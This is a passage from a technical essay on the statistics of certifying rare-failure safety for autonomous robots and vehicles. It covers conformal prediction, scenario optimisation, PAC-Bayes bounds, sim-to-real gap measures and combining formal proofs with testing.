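With fewer recordings, the radius is infinite under the definition in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025), so the robot would have to assume that the pedestrian could be anywhere. Dividing δ across 30 steps raises the minimum to 2,999,999 recordings. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the division by scoring each episode by its largest error, which brings the minimum back to 99,999.

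At that minimum, the radius equals the largest error in the set. If one jogger turned round and ended up 6 metres from the predicted position, the robot must stay 6.5 metres from everyone's predicted position, which is impossible on an ordinary pavement.

Even 99,999 recordings don't show that this particular radius is good enough. The guarantee averages over all the sets of recordings that the developer might have collected, as well as over the next pedestrian. The developer has only one set. Binny and Dixit use a version of the guarantee for a fixed set, and when the radius is the largest of n errors, it reduces to a familiar formula. The chance that the true miss rate is above θ is

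$$(1-\theta)^n$$

With 99,999 recordings, this chance is 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 300,000, the same number as in the zero-failure test.

Recordings of pedestrians are cheaper than test crossings, and the developer can reuse them for a new predictor as long as nobody has tuned that predictor on them.

A miss is also less serious than an unsafe crossing, which requires the pedestrian to end up close to the robot as well as far from the predicted position. If fewer than 1 miss in 100 leads to an unsafe crossing, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would be low enough, and 3,000 recordings could establish it. But showing that fewer than 1 miss in 100 is dangerous takes about 300 harmless misses. At 1 miss per 1,000 crossings, collecting them takes 300,000 crossings, so the developer saves time only by staging the misses.

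### Good coverage on average

Suppose 5% of pedestrians are children. A radius that contains 99% of adults and 19% of children contains 95% of pedestrians overall, so it meets a 95% guarantee. Conformal prediction guarantees only this overall figure, called marginal coverage, and not the figure for each kind of situation, called conditional coverage.

The usual fix is to sort the recordings into groups and calculate a radius for each. The robot must then identify each pedestrian's group, and each group needs enough recordings. At a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs recordings of 99,999 children, which means recording about 2 million pedestrians. Children at dusk would need a further set. There is a limit to how far this subdivision can go. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that if situations vary continuously, no distribution-free method can guarantee coverage in every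 one of them with regions of useful size.

### Pedestrians who react to the robot

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't change how pedestrians behave, which they consider roughly true of a car that drives cautiously. But adding the radius to the planner changes how the robot moves. A robot that used to pass close behind people now waits for them, and some of them stop to let it go first, so the new pedestrians are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones.

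Binny and Dixit measured the effect in simulations of vehicles that avoid one another. When three vehicles all used conformal radii calibrated once on 1,000 runs, the miss rate was 40.4%, against a target of at most 10%. When only one of two vehicles used the radii, the same procedure gave a miss rate of 0.3%, against a target of 15%, and that vehicle kept so far away from the other that it sometimes got stuck. A developer therefore can't assume that the actual miss rate will stay within the target.

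To repair this, they calibrate in rounds. They collect 250 runs, adjust the radius and repeat with the new radius until it settles. After four rounds, the three-vehicle simulation had 11.0% misses, or 7.1% if they also retrained the predictor each time. The 11.0% is still slightly above the target, and when they continued that version for more rounds, the radius began to change again. These percentages also make the result look better than it is, because they count individual predictions, while the target limits the share of runs with any miss at a given look-ahead time. Binny and Dixit prove that the rounds converge if any change in the radius leads to a change in the next round's radius that is smaller by at least a fixed percentage.

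Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead enlarge the radius before each change of policy:

$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here q is the radius measured under the old policy, the double bars give the largest difference between the two policies' commands, and β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of that difference. In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, and the predictor ignored this reaction. A radius calibrated once contained the pedestrian's whole path in almost no runs, against a target of 90%. With the extra margin, coverage stayed at the target and the radius settled at 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 for the one that failed. (Leaving the radius wasn't necessarily dangerous, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.)

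The margin requires a limit on how strongly pedestrians react, and nobody knows that limit for real streets. If it is estimated from data, the guarantee depends on the estimate. The method also needs a starting radius that is already safe and a new set of runs after each policy change. In the car simulation, each set had 1,000 runs for a 10% miss rate. To allow for an unlucky sample, the formula subtracts √(ln(1/α)/2n) from the accepted miss rate, where n is the number of runs and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence and a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the subtracted term is larger than the miss rate until n reaches 15 billion, the same number that Hoeffding's inequality gave. The exact formula used by Binny and Dixit would reduce this to about 300,000 runs per policy change.

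A robot can also adjust its radius while it works, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this for robots in crowds and obtains a limit on the long-run share of misses, under stated conditions. This lets the robot adapt to changes in behaviour, but a long-run limit does not bound the miss rate on any particular day. A robot that missed every pedestrian for one hour every 11 years, and none in between, would have a long-run miss rate of about 1 in 100,000.

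### Fitting a design to recorded crossings

In scenario optimisation, an engineer sets a design's few adjustable numbers to the best values that work in all N sampled scenarios, and a theorem bounds the probability that the design fails in the next one. For example, the engineer might look for the shortest distance at which the robot can start braking and still be safe in every sampled crossing.

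Marco Campi and Simone Garatti published the standard bound in 2008. It applies if the problem is convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and if there is always exactly one best design. Let d be the number of adjustable values and V the probability that the chosen design fails in a new scenario. Then

$$P(V>\varepsilon)\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

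The probability on the left ranges over the N scenarios that the engineer happened to draw, while V ranges over the next scenario.

With one adjustable value, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the bound is the zero-failure count. The developer needs 300,000 crossings to set the braking distance for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. With d values, the sum is the same as in the Clopper–Pearson method with d − 1 failures. Each additional value therefore requires as much extra testing as one additional unsafe crossing, so the developer needs 474,000 crossings to set two values and 1.7 million to set eleven.

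This penalty arises because the engineer fits the design to the same crossings that serve as evidence for it. At most d of the crossings determine the result. The braking distance, for instance, depends only on the crossing that needed the most room.

Scenario optimisation therefore suits a safety filter with a few settings better than a neural network. Training a network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even if it did, a million weights would require about 100 billion crossings.

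He and colleagues describe a related bound on value at risk, a measure from finance, and credit it to Akella, Ahmadi and Ames. Let Y measure danger in one scenario, with positive values for failures. (The robustness score with a minus sign would do, if a score of exactly zero counts as safe here.) The value at risk at level ε is the smallest number that Y exceeds with a probability of at most ε. If ζ is the largest Y in N independent runs, then

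$$P\big(\zeta\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(Y)\big)\ \ge\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If no run fails, ζ is at most zero, and ε is an upper limit on the failure rate with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same bound as the zero-failure count gives. He and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that ζ is at most zero, but ζ is the worst result of the test and doesn't depend on ε. If even one run fails, this version of the test gives no bound on the failure rate for any choice of ε.

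The value-at-risk bound uses information that a count of failures leaves out. Suppose the worst of 300,000 crossings has a robustness score of 0.1. The developer can then claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 crossing in 100,000 has a score below 0.1, which is stronger than saying that fewer than 1 in 100,000 breaks the rule.

### Barrier functions and safe sets from samples

A control barrier function has to satisfy its inequality in every state, which is hard to prove when a learned policy chooses the commands. Engineers can instead pick a formula with a few coefficients, draw random states and use scenario optimisation to find coefficients that satisfy the inequality in every sampled state. This limits the share of all states in which the inequality fails. That share differs from the failure rate because a robot passes through many states during one crossing.

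The same difficulty affects invariant sets, which are sets of states that the robot should never leave. The sampled version allows rare exits:

$$P(z_{t+1}\in\Phi\mid z_t\in\Phi)>1-\alpha$$

z is the state, Φ is the failure-free set, and α is the accepted probability of an exit at each step. A six-second crossing with five decisions a second has 30 steps, so the robot may leave Φ on a fraction of up to about 30α of its crossings. To keep this below 1 in 100,000, α must be below 1 in 3 million. Showing that takes about 9 million sampled steps without an exit, the number in 300,000 crossings. The developer can't divide fewer crossings into more steps instead, because successive steps aren't independent. States must also be as common in the sample as on real crossings.

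Both methods can be far too cautious, since they treat every exit from the set as a failure. As with a safety filter, if a jogger breaks the assumption about walking speed on 1 crossing in 500, neither can prove a failure rate below 1 in 500, even if the robot gets past nearly all of those joggers safely. A larger set would help only if the robot could also be relied on to stay inside it. He and colleagues expect this problem to get worse for machines in complicated surroundings, and prefer to sample whole scenarios and count failures directly.

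### Guarantees for a policy and its training data

The PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) approach can give a bound for a policy with many weights, using the environments it was trained in. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied this approach to robots. An environment is everything outside the robot, such as the arrangement of obstacles it must fly through. The developer has N training environments, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and can run or simulate the robot in each one. Each run is given a loss from 0 to 1, with higher values being worse.

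Instead of a single policy, training produces a probability distribution P over policies, from which the robot draws one at random. In practice this can mean adding a small random change to each weight of a network. Before looking at the training environments, the developer must also fix a starting distribution P₀, known as the prior. A standard form of the bound states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

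$$C_{\text{new}}(P)\ \le\ C_{\text{train}}(P)+\sqrt{\frac{KL(P\Vert P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

C_train is the average cost in the training environments and C_new is the expected cost in new ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. If P₀ gives equal weight to 1,000 policies and training selects one of them, KL is ln(1,000), or 6.9. With 1,000 training environments and δ = 1%, the square root is 0.089, so a policy that never failed in training has a guaranteed success rate of 91.1%.

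The bound holds for every distribution P at once, so the developer can search for the one that minimises the right-hand side. Majumdar and colleagues train their policies this way. The search favours policies that do well in training without moving far from the prior.

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments. The expected cost is an average over new environments and over the random choice of policy, because PAC-Bayes evaluates the expected performance of a randomised predictor (*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, 2026). If the factory draws one policy for each robot and never changes it, the guarantee covers only the average performance across robots, and some robots may perform much worse.

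A good prior makes the guarantee much stronger. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020), a simulated robot arm learned to grasp mugs from expert demonstrations, which gave a prior with a success rate of 83.3%. Further training on 500 other mugs raised the guaranteed success rate to 93.0%, with a probability of 99%, and the arm succeeded in 98.4% of 500 new simulated environments. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) raised the guarantee to 94.6% with the same 500 mugs by adding artificial ones from a generative model. Simply counting the 8 failures in the 500 tests of the first arm gives a higher bound, about 96.5% at the same confidence, but this requires 500 environments not used in training. PAC-Bayes can give its guarantee without them.

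That advantage disappears when failures must be very rare. A sharper version of the bound replaces the square root when the cost is near zero. Even so, if training selects one of 1,000 policies and that policy never fails on the training crossings, the developer needs about 1.8 million of those crossings to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. Training on some crossings and then testing the finished policy on 300,000 others would usually take less work.

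Majumdar and colleagues also tested their method on a real Parrot Swing drone, which had to fly between obstacles using a simulated depth sensor. They trained it in 1,000 simulated environments and obtained a guarantee that it would avoid a collision in at least 88.6% of new ones. The drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights inside a netted area, or 90%. This is consistent with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because 20 flights are too few to establish, at 95% confidence, more than that the true success rate is above about 72%. The guarantee also allows a collision on up to about 1 flight in 9, in environments like the simulated ones.

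## The gap between the tested conditions and the real world

The drone's guarantee covered only environments like the simulated ones it was trained in. Every claim based on simulation has this limit, because no simulator exactly copies the machine or its surroundings.

### Two mismatches

A simulator can be wrong about the agent's behaviour, which He and colleagues call φ, or the behaviour of its surroundings, which they call π. For example, a simulated delivery robot might stop from 2 metres per second within 1 metre, while the real one, with worn brakes, needs 1.3 metres. That is a mismatch in φ, and so is a smear on the real camera lens that isn't simulated. If 1 real pedestrian in 50 steps off the kerb while looking at a phone and no simulated pedestrian does, the mismatch is in π.

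Extra simulated runs do not narrow the gap between the simulated and real failure rates. Suppose the robot fails on 2 in a million simulated crossings and 20 in a million real ones. After 3 million simulated crossings, the developer will typically have seen 6 failures and can claim, at 95% confidence, a simulated rate below 4 in a million. After 300 million, that limit falls to about 2.1 in a million, but the real rate is still 20 in a million, twice the threshold of 10 in a million.

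The two mismatches can also hide each other by cancelling out. Brakes that work too well in the simulator lower the simulated failure rate, and pedestrians who are too careless raise it, so the simulated rate may match the real one by luck. After a software update that relies less on the brakes, the two errors would no longer cancel.

He and colleagues suggest tracing differences in the agent's behaviour to perception, decision-making, control or physical dynamics, correcting the simulator, and then comparing scenarios collected in simulation and in reality. This improves the simulator, but a proof also needs a limit on the remaining difference.

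### Adding the difference

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event:

$$d=\max_A\big|P_{\text{real}}(A)-P_{\text{sim}}(A)\big|$$

An event A is any set of scenarios, such as "it is raining" or "a child is within 2 metres". "The robot fails" is also an event, so

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+d$$

If simulation shows that the robot fails on at most 4 in a million crossings, d must be at most 6 in a million. d has to be below θ however good the simulated result is.

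Few simulators can bring d close to that threshold. If it rains on 20% of simulated crossings and 21% of real ones, d is at least 0.01, a thousand times the threshold, even if rain never causes the robot to fail. Differences also build up during a crossing. If the pedestrians' behaviour differs by a distance of 0.001 at each of 30 steps, d for the whole crossing can reach about 0.03.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, avoid irrelevant differences such as the rain by comparing only the outcomes of the runs. When the outcome is either failure or success, they assume that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, so their upper limit on the real rate is the Clopper–Pearson limit from simulation plus α. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by varying how uncertain its starting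 position was. The limit held at the stated confidence whenever the failure rate rose by no more than α. But they tried values of α up to 15 percentage points, and the delivery robot's threshold is only a thousandth of a percentage point. They concede that choosing α "may be challenging". For a yes-or-no outcome that is an understatement, because α must bound the unknown difference between the real and simulated failure rates.

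Setting a limit on d from data takes many real crossings. Any event that happens on 1 real crossing in 100,000 and never in the simulator makes d at least 1 in 100,000. To rule out such events at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 real crossings without one, as many as testing the robot directly would take. The developer also has to be able to recognise such an event. Cameras on lamp posts could record these crossings cheaply, but the recordings would be valid only for people who behave the same whether or not a robot is in the street.

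### Gaps measured in centimetres

Total variation is a poor measure of small physical errors. If the simulated robot always stops after exactly 1 metre and the real one after 1.001 metres, the two have no outcome in common and d is 1, its highest possible value. Measuring the mismatch as a distance makes more sense for the robot's own motion.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses sampling to measure the gap between a simulator and the real machine. The developer draws N random pairs of a state and a command, tries each pair on the real machine and in the simulator, and records the largest difference between the results. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the probability that a new random pair produces a larger difference is at most ε. If the largest difference is 2 centimetres, and someone proves that the simulated robot stays safe even when every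 step is off by up to 2 centimetres, the proof also covers every real run in which no step is off by more than that.

Covering all 30 steps of a crossing takes about 9 million independent trials, as it did for invariant sets. At 0.2 seconds each, the trials add up to 500 hours of motion, plus the time to set up each one, and none of them requires a pedestrian. However, the states and commands must be as common in the sample as in real use, and a new policy may change how common they are.

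Two papers bound averages instead. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a separate bound for each state and command, which helps if the gap is large only on wet ramps. But the bound applies to the noisy system's average response, so a wheel that slips once in a million steps would barely affect it. *SPiDR* (2025) uses the spread of the simulated outcomes to bound the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move those outcomes to turn them into the real ones. For the two stopping distances above, the Wasserstein distance is 1 millimetre, a far more sensible figure than d = 1.

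The average gap can be small even when rare errors are large. Suppose a developer wants to show that the real robot strays more than 10 centimetres from its simulated position on fewer than 1 crossing in 100,000. If the developer knows only the average gap, that average must be below 1 micrometre.

### Multiplying by a ratio

Dividing the two probabilities gives a much more forgiving bound than subtracting them. If every scenario is at most r times as likely in reality as in simulation, then

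$$p_{\text{real}}=\sum_x f(x)\,P_{\text{real}}(x)\ \le\ \sum_x f(x)\,r\,P_{\text{sim}}(x)=r\,p_{\text{sim}}$$

With r = 3, the delivery robot's simulated rate has to be below 3.3 in a million, which takes 900,000 simulated crossings without a failure instead of 300,000. With r = 20, it takes 6 million crossings, which would run in a week at ten a second. The difference in rainfall that made the additive bound useless gives an r of only 1.05.

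The difficulty is that the limit has to hold for every scenario. Ratios multiply when independent conditions combine, so if ten conditions are each 1.5 times as common in reality, all ten together are 58 times as common. And if the simulator can't produce a scenario at all, such as a skateboarder towed by a dog, r is infinite. The developer can set such scenarios aside. Let N be the set of scenarios that are more than r times as likely in reality. Then

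$$p_{\text{real}}\ \le\ r\,p_{\text{sim}}+P_{\text{real}}(N)$$

This brings back the problem with d, because N itself must have a probability below the threshold.

Ratios also work better for the machine's surroundings than for the machine itself. If a robot's brakes are always weaker than the simulated ones, the robot follows paths that never occur in the simulator, so r is infinite again. A developer would do better to set a limit in centimetres on the robot's own error, include that error in the simulation, and use a ratio for the pedestrians.

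He and colleagues propose measuring the mismatch in the surroundings with density-ratio estimation, though they don't work out the details. A common version trains a classifier to tell real scenarios from simulated ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, and the classifier gives a scenario a 75% chance of being real, that scenario is about three times as likely in reality as in simulation. If the developer had the exact ratio for each scenario, they could use the ratios as importance-sampling weights to correct the failure rate measured in simulation.

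The classifier is accurate only where it has plenty of examples, and the largest ratios may belong to rare scenarios. Counting has the same weakness. If a kind of crossing makes up 1 in 100,000 simulated crossings and doesn't appear among 10,000 recorded ones, it could still be up to 30 times as common in reality as in the simulation, at 95% confidence.

### Correcting simulation with a few real trials

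If the developer can run some tests on the real machine, these can correct the simulated result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. It tests n situations both in reality and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. With y as the real score and s as the simulated score, the estimate is

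$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s_i)+\frac1{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}s_i$$

The second term is the average simulated score, and the first term corrects it by the average error in the paired tests. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average provided that all the situations are drawn at random from the same distribution.

Badithela and colleagues tried this on a Franka Panda arm that picked up and put down about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The other policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model, which they had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. They scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). They built the simulated twins by generating a 3D model of each object from one photograph, and averaged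 each simulated score over many slightly different starting positions because a single run predicts a single real attempt poorly.

With 60 paired objects, the tomato policy scored an average of 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the correction was 0.058. Adding this to the policy's average over all the simulations, which included 700 further objects and came to about 0.175, gives an estimate of 0.233. The 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. For the same precision, SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing without simulation for the tomato policy, and over 20% fewer for π0.

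The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which situations cause trouble. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π0 with four starting positions. When the researchers left out the hardest position, π0's real score rose to 0.98 and the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulations no longer helped, because the differences between paired real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did. π0 now failed so rarely that the simulator would have had to predict occasional slips, which it couldn't do, and the same problem arises with a robot that is nearly safe enough.

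Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a similar correction for driving. With n paired tests, k simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by

$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

One study used 138 real drives through junctions, a simulation of each of those drives, and 781 further simulations to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle. Adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, a precision that would have taken 807 drives to match without simulation. The simulator reconstructs recorded drives, which helps to explain why the correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9.

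For a walking robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulations were almost useless. Luo and colleagues then trained a network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This cut the variance by 6%, about as much as adding a dozen real trials to the original 200. They calculate that the same precision without simulation would have required 38% more real trials, but that figure leaves out the real trials used to train the network. Badithela and colleagues also warn that the confidence intervals in *Sim2Val* can be too narrow. In some of their tests on artificial data with many simulated results, the intervals contained the true average less often than their stated confidence level.

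None of this reduces the number of real crossings needed to bound a very low failure rate. In paired tests, a real failure either has a simulated twin that also fails or one that doesn't, so

$$p_{\text{real}}\ \le\ p_{\text{sim}}+P(\text{real crossing fails, simulated twin is safe})$$

A developer needs about 300,000 paired crossings to show that the last probability is below 1 in 100,000, unless they have some other reason to trust the simulator. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not capture what matters for safety.

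### Learned traffic and generated video

Replaying recorded traffic keeps the other road users realistic until the car under test does something that the recorded car did not. If it brakes earlier, for example, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording. Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of junction simulation, one in which other vehicles kept to a fixed path and one in which they reacted. For the share of runs with a time to collision below 1 second, the correlation between the two was only about 0.43.

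A learned traffic model makes simulated road users react by predicting from recordings what people would do. Developers can check it against recordings it wasn't trained on. If the model predicts that another car cuts in during 3% of all minutes, about 3% of the recorded minutes should contain a cut-in. But recordings are scarcest for the second before a crash, so developers have little to check the model against there. The range of behavior it can produce also depends on what data the developers collected and what behavior they allowed. For example, the traffic that Feng and colleagues built from recordings of dry daytime highways contained no emergency braking.

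A video world model replaces the physics engine as well, using an image and a series of commands to generate a video of what would happen. Such models are quick to set up, but Badithela and colleagues note that they still hallucinate and struggle to capture real physics. The models also learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they tend to show success even when the commands should lead to failure.

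In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues address this bias with a model called HF-WM. They altered the commands from successful runs, for example by opening the gripper too early, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the commands and looked physically plausible. They then measured how much the commands inferred from each generated video differed from the true ones. This error was 60% larger on failed runs than on successful ones for OSCAR, the best rival on this measure, but only 2% larger for HF-WM.

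Tu and colleagues examined whether HF-WM could replace real tests, using six general-purpose robot policies and 90 real sessions for each. HF-WM generated a video of each session from the first image and the policy's commands, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, with an average error of 2.41 percentage points, and the predictions ranked the policies in almost the right order.

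A correlation of 0.983 is impressive for choosing between policies, but because it comes from only six policies, it is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.84 under the usual assumptions. The commands were also fixed in advance, so the policies never had to react to the generated images. They would have to when a developer tests new software, and an error in one image could then lead to a wrong command, which would distort the next image. The failures that HF-WM learned to generate come from faulty arm and gripper movements, not from events such as a child reaching into the scene.

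Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates would be weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose six versions of the delivery robot fail on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of simulated crossings, and each real rate is 0.1 percentage points higher because low sun blinds the real camera. The correlation is 1, but a seventh version that never fails in simulation would still fail on 1 real crossing in 1,000, a hundred times the accepted rate of 1 in 100,000. An error of 2.41 percentage points is about 2,400 times the accepted rate. And 90 sessions would almost never include a failure that occurs once in 100,000, so they can't show whether the simulator would reproduce it.

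Matching failure totals can also hide disagreement about individual cases. If a robot fails in 9 of 90 real sessions and 9 of 90 generated ones, the generated failures may not correspond to any of the real ones.

A more relevant test is to recreate known real failures in the simulator. If a share s of all real failures would also occur in simulation, then

$$p_{\text{real}}\ \le\ \frac{p_{\text{sim}}}{s}$$

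This is the same correction as for a checker that misses some failures. If the simulator reproduces all of 59 real failures, s is above 0.95 at 95% confidence, and the correction is small. This bound holds only if the 59 are a fair sample of the failures that occur in use, and they won't include failures caused by low sun if nobody has noticed any yet.

### People who adapt to the machine

Every bound so far compares the simulator with one fixed distribution of real scenarios, but that distribution changes as people learn how the robot behaves. For example, pedestrians who find that the robot always gives way may stop looking before they cross. People across a whole city won't pick up this habit from a trial with ten robots, but they might from a fleet of a thousand, so the trial can't measure how people will behave around the larger fleet.

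He and colleagues count the behaviour of other drivers among the variables that hardly depend on the agent. This seems optimistic, since people may treat a car differently once they know that it always brakes. For people who do react, the paper assumes the reasonable worst case, which can include deliberate attempts to defeat the safety measures. Let q be the share of crossings with someone who behaves this way, p₀ the rate of failures on ordinary crossings, and p_worst the highest failure rate that any permitted behaviour can cause. Then

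$$p_{\text{real}}\ \le\ p_0+q\,p_{\text{worst}}$$

Suppose p₀ is 4 in a million, and teenagers who jump out at the right moment can make the robot fail on 5 in 1,000 of the crossings where they try it. If they do this on 1 crossing in 1,000 (q = 0.001), the limit is 9 in a million, and the robot passes because the threshold is 10 in a million. If a popular video makes this ten times as common, the limit rises to 54 in a million and the robot no longer passes. The developer could avoid estimating q by treating every pedestrian as an adversary, but the limit would then be at least 5 in 1,000, which is 500 times the threshold.

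The result also depends on which behaviour counts as permitted. It is fairly safe to assume that people stay within physical limits, such as not running at 15 metres per second, but less safe to assume that they stay within legal ones, because the people most likely to attack a robot are among the least likely to obey the law.

Finding p_worst is hard too, because a search can miss the worst behaviour. For a fixed list of 100 tricks, the developer could run 300,000 simulated crossings with each, which takes five weeks in total at ten runs a second. If there are no failures, the developer can claim at 95% confidence that even the worst trick on the list causes fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 simulated attempts. Only a proof can cover tricks that nobody has listed, such as a proof that a safety filter works whatever a pedestrian does below a certain speed.

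Attackers also reuse inputs that cause failures. A pattern of stickers that confuses the camera might occur by chance once in a billion crossings, but someone who discovers it can put it up every afternoon. A low average failure rate does not protect against this, because the attacker chooses the scenario.

### New cities and new software

The ratio bound works between two real places as well as between a simulator and a street. Suppose the robot's failure rate in one city is at most 2 in a million, and no scenario is more than four times as likely in the next city. Then the old evidence is enough to show that the failure rate in the next city is at most 8 in a million. If the new city has trams and the old one had none, the developer needs separate evidence about trams.

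Conditions also change on the streets where a robot already works. If a change makes the robots much less safe, the operator of a large fleet will notice. A thousand robots make 50,000 crossings a day, so if the failure rate rises from 1 to 10 in 100,000, unsafe crossings rise from one every two days to five a day. At the higher rate, ten robots would have about one every three weeks, which their operator could easily attribute to chance. An operator can detect a change sooner by tracking how often common conditions occur. If the share of crossings at dusk doubles from 1% to 2%, even ten robots will make about 140 of them in a fortnight instead of 70. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to record.

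A software update leaves some of the evidence intact:

| Evidence collected with the old version | Does it apply to the new version? |
|---|---|
| Recordings of pedestrians | Yes, if people treat the new version the same way |
| Measured error in the simulated motion | Yes, if the hardware is the same and the speeds and commands are similar |
| Simulated crossings | No, but repeating them is cheap |
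| Paired real and simulated tests | Only partly, since the new policy may be sensitive to other flaws in the simulator |
| Real crossings without a failure | Only where both versions act alike |

The last row can be made precise. Let c be the share of crossings on which the two versions would give different commands at any point, and q_c the new version's failure rate on those crossings. Everywhere else, the new version fails only if the old one would have failed, so

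$$p_{\text{new}}\ \le\ p_{\text{old}}+c\,q_c$$

If the old version's rate is at most 5 in a million and the versions differ on 1 crossing in 100, the developer has to show that q_c is below 5 in 10,000. That takes about 6,000 crossings of the affected kind. Collecting that many in the street would take 600,000 crossings, so the developer would have to stage or simulate them. Running the new software on the old recordings shows where the versions first disagree, and Luo and colleagues describe simulators that can continue a recorded scene from such a point.

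This suits a patch to one component, such as a new rule for trams. A retrained network gives slightly different commands on almost every crossing, so c is close to 1 and the old crossings prove almost nothing. Luo and colleagues suggest a weaker use for old data, replacing the simulator in their correction with logs from the earlier policy. A few paired trials then show how well the old results predict the new ones. This can make the estimate of an average more precise, but it has the same limits with rare failures as before.

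Choosing between several candidate updates creates another error. Suppose a developer simulates 20 candidates, calculates a 95% limit for each and releases the one with the lowest limit. If all 20 are equally good, there is a 64% chance that the lowest limit is too low, because this happens whenever any of the 20 limits is too low. Vincent and colleagues found the same effect with 20 plans for a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg. The limit for the chosen plan was wrong more often than the stated error rate allowed until they made each of the 20 limits stricter. For the delivery robot, their correction raises the requirement from 300,000 clean simulated crossings to about 600,000 for each candidate.

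## Combining proofs and tests into one bound

A proof can show that the robot is safe on some crossings, but it leaves the failure rate on the others unknown. Tests can estimate that rate, but they need a great many runs when failures are rare. He and colleagues propose combining the two. The developer proves that f = 0 for every scenario in the verified region Ω, samples scenarios outside Ω, and adds allowances for everything that could make the sample misleading.

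### Three allowances

Let r(φ, π) be the probability that a crossing lies outside Ω and is unsafe, for the real robot φ on the real street π. This is the whole residual risk, because no crossing inside Ω is unsafe. Hats mark the simulator's versions, and m is the average of f over the simulated runs. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

$$r(\phi,\pi)=m+[r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)-m]+[r(\phi,\hat\pi)-r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)]+[r(\phi,\pi)-r(\phi,\hat\pi)]$$

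Everything on the right cancels except r(φ, π), so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. No bracket is larger than its absolute value, and so, by the triangle inequality,

$$r(\phi,\pi)\ \le\ m+\underbrace{|r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)-m|}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{|r(\phi,\hat\pi)-r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)|}_{\text{agent}}+\underbrace{|r(\phi,\pi)-r(\phi,\hat\pi)|}_{\text{surroundings}}$$

By the first theorem of He and colleagues, if the right side is below θ, the real risk is too. For example, suppose that no simulated run fails, that the sampling error is at most 4 in a million, and that the simulated robot's inaccuracy adds at most 2 in a million and the simulated street's at most 3. The total is 9 in a million, and the delivery robot passes.

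The quantity r(φ, π̂) describes a real robot among simulated pedestrians. Feng and colleagues used a similar setup when they drove a real Lincoln among simulated cars, so a developer can at least study the agent's error separately.

The theorem only lists the three errors that the developer has to bound. All three depend on unknown rates, so each needs an upper limit from another source, such as a confidence limit for the sampling error and a comparison of simulation with reality for the other two.

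### A missing weight

The main text of the paper leaves out a factor. Since the simulated runs all lie outside Ω, m estimates how often the robot fails on those crossings, while the other quantities count failures among all crossings. Let w be the share of crossings outside Ω and q the failure rate on them. Then

$$\text{residual risk}=w\,q$$

Suppose w is 10% and q is 50 in a million. The residual risk is then 5 in a million, half the threshold. But as the number of runs grows, m approaches 50 in a million and the sampling term approaches 50 − 5 = 45 in a million. The right side of the inequality is then at least 95 in a million, 19 times the true risk. The inequality is still correct, but the robot could never pass, however long the developer tested it. The proof in the appendix does include the factor w, so there m approaches 5 in a million and the sampling term approaches zero.

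A second theorem in the appendix states that setting Ω aside reduces the overall error. According to its proof, only the sampling error changes. The two mismatch errors stay the same because f is 0 inside Ω, so those crossings never contributed to them. If the simulator's brakes are too good and this hides 2 failures in a million, those 2 remain hidden after the developer proves the other crossings safe.

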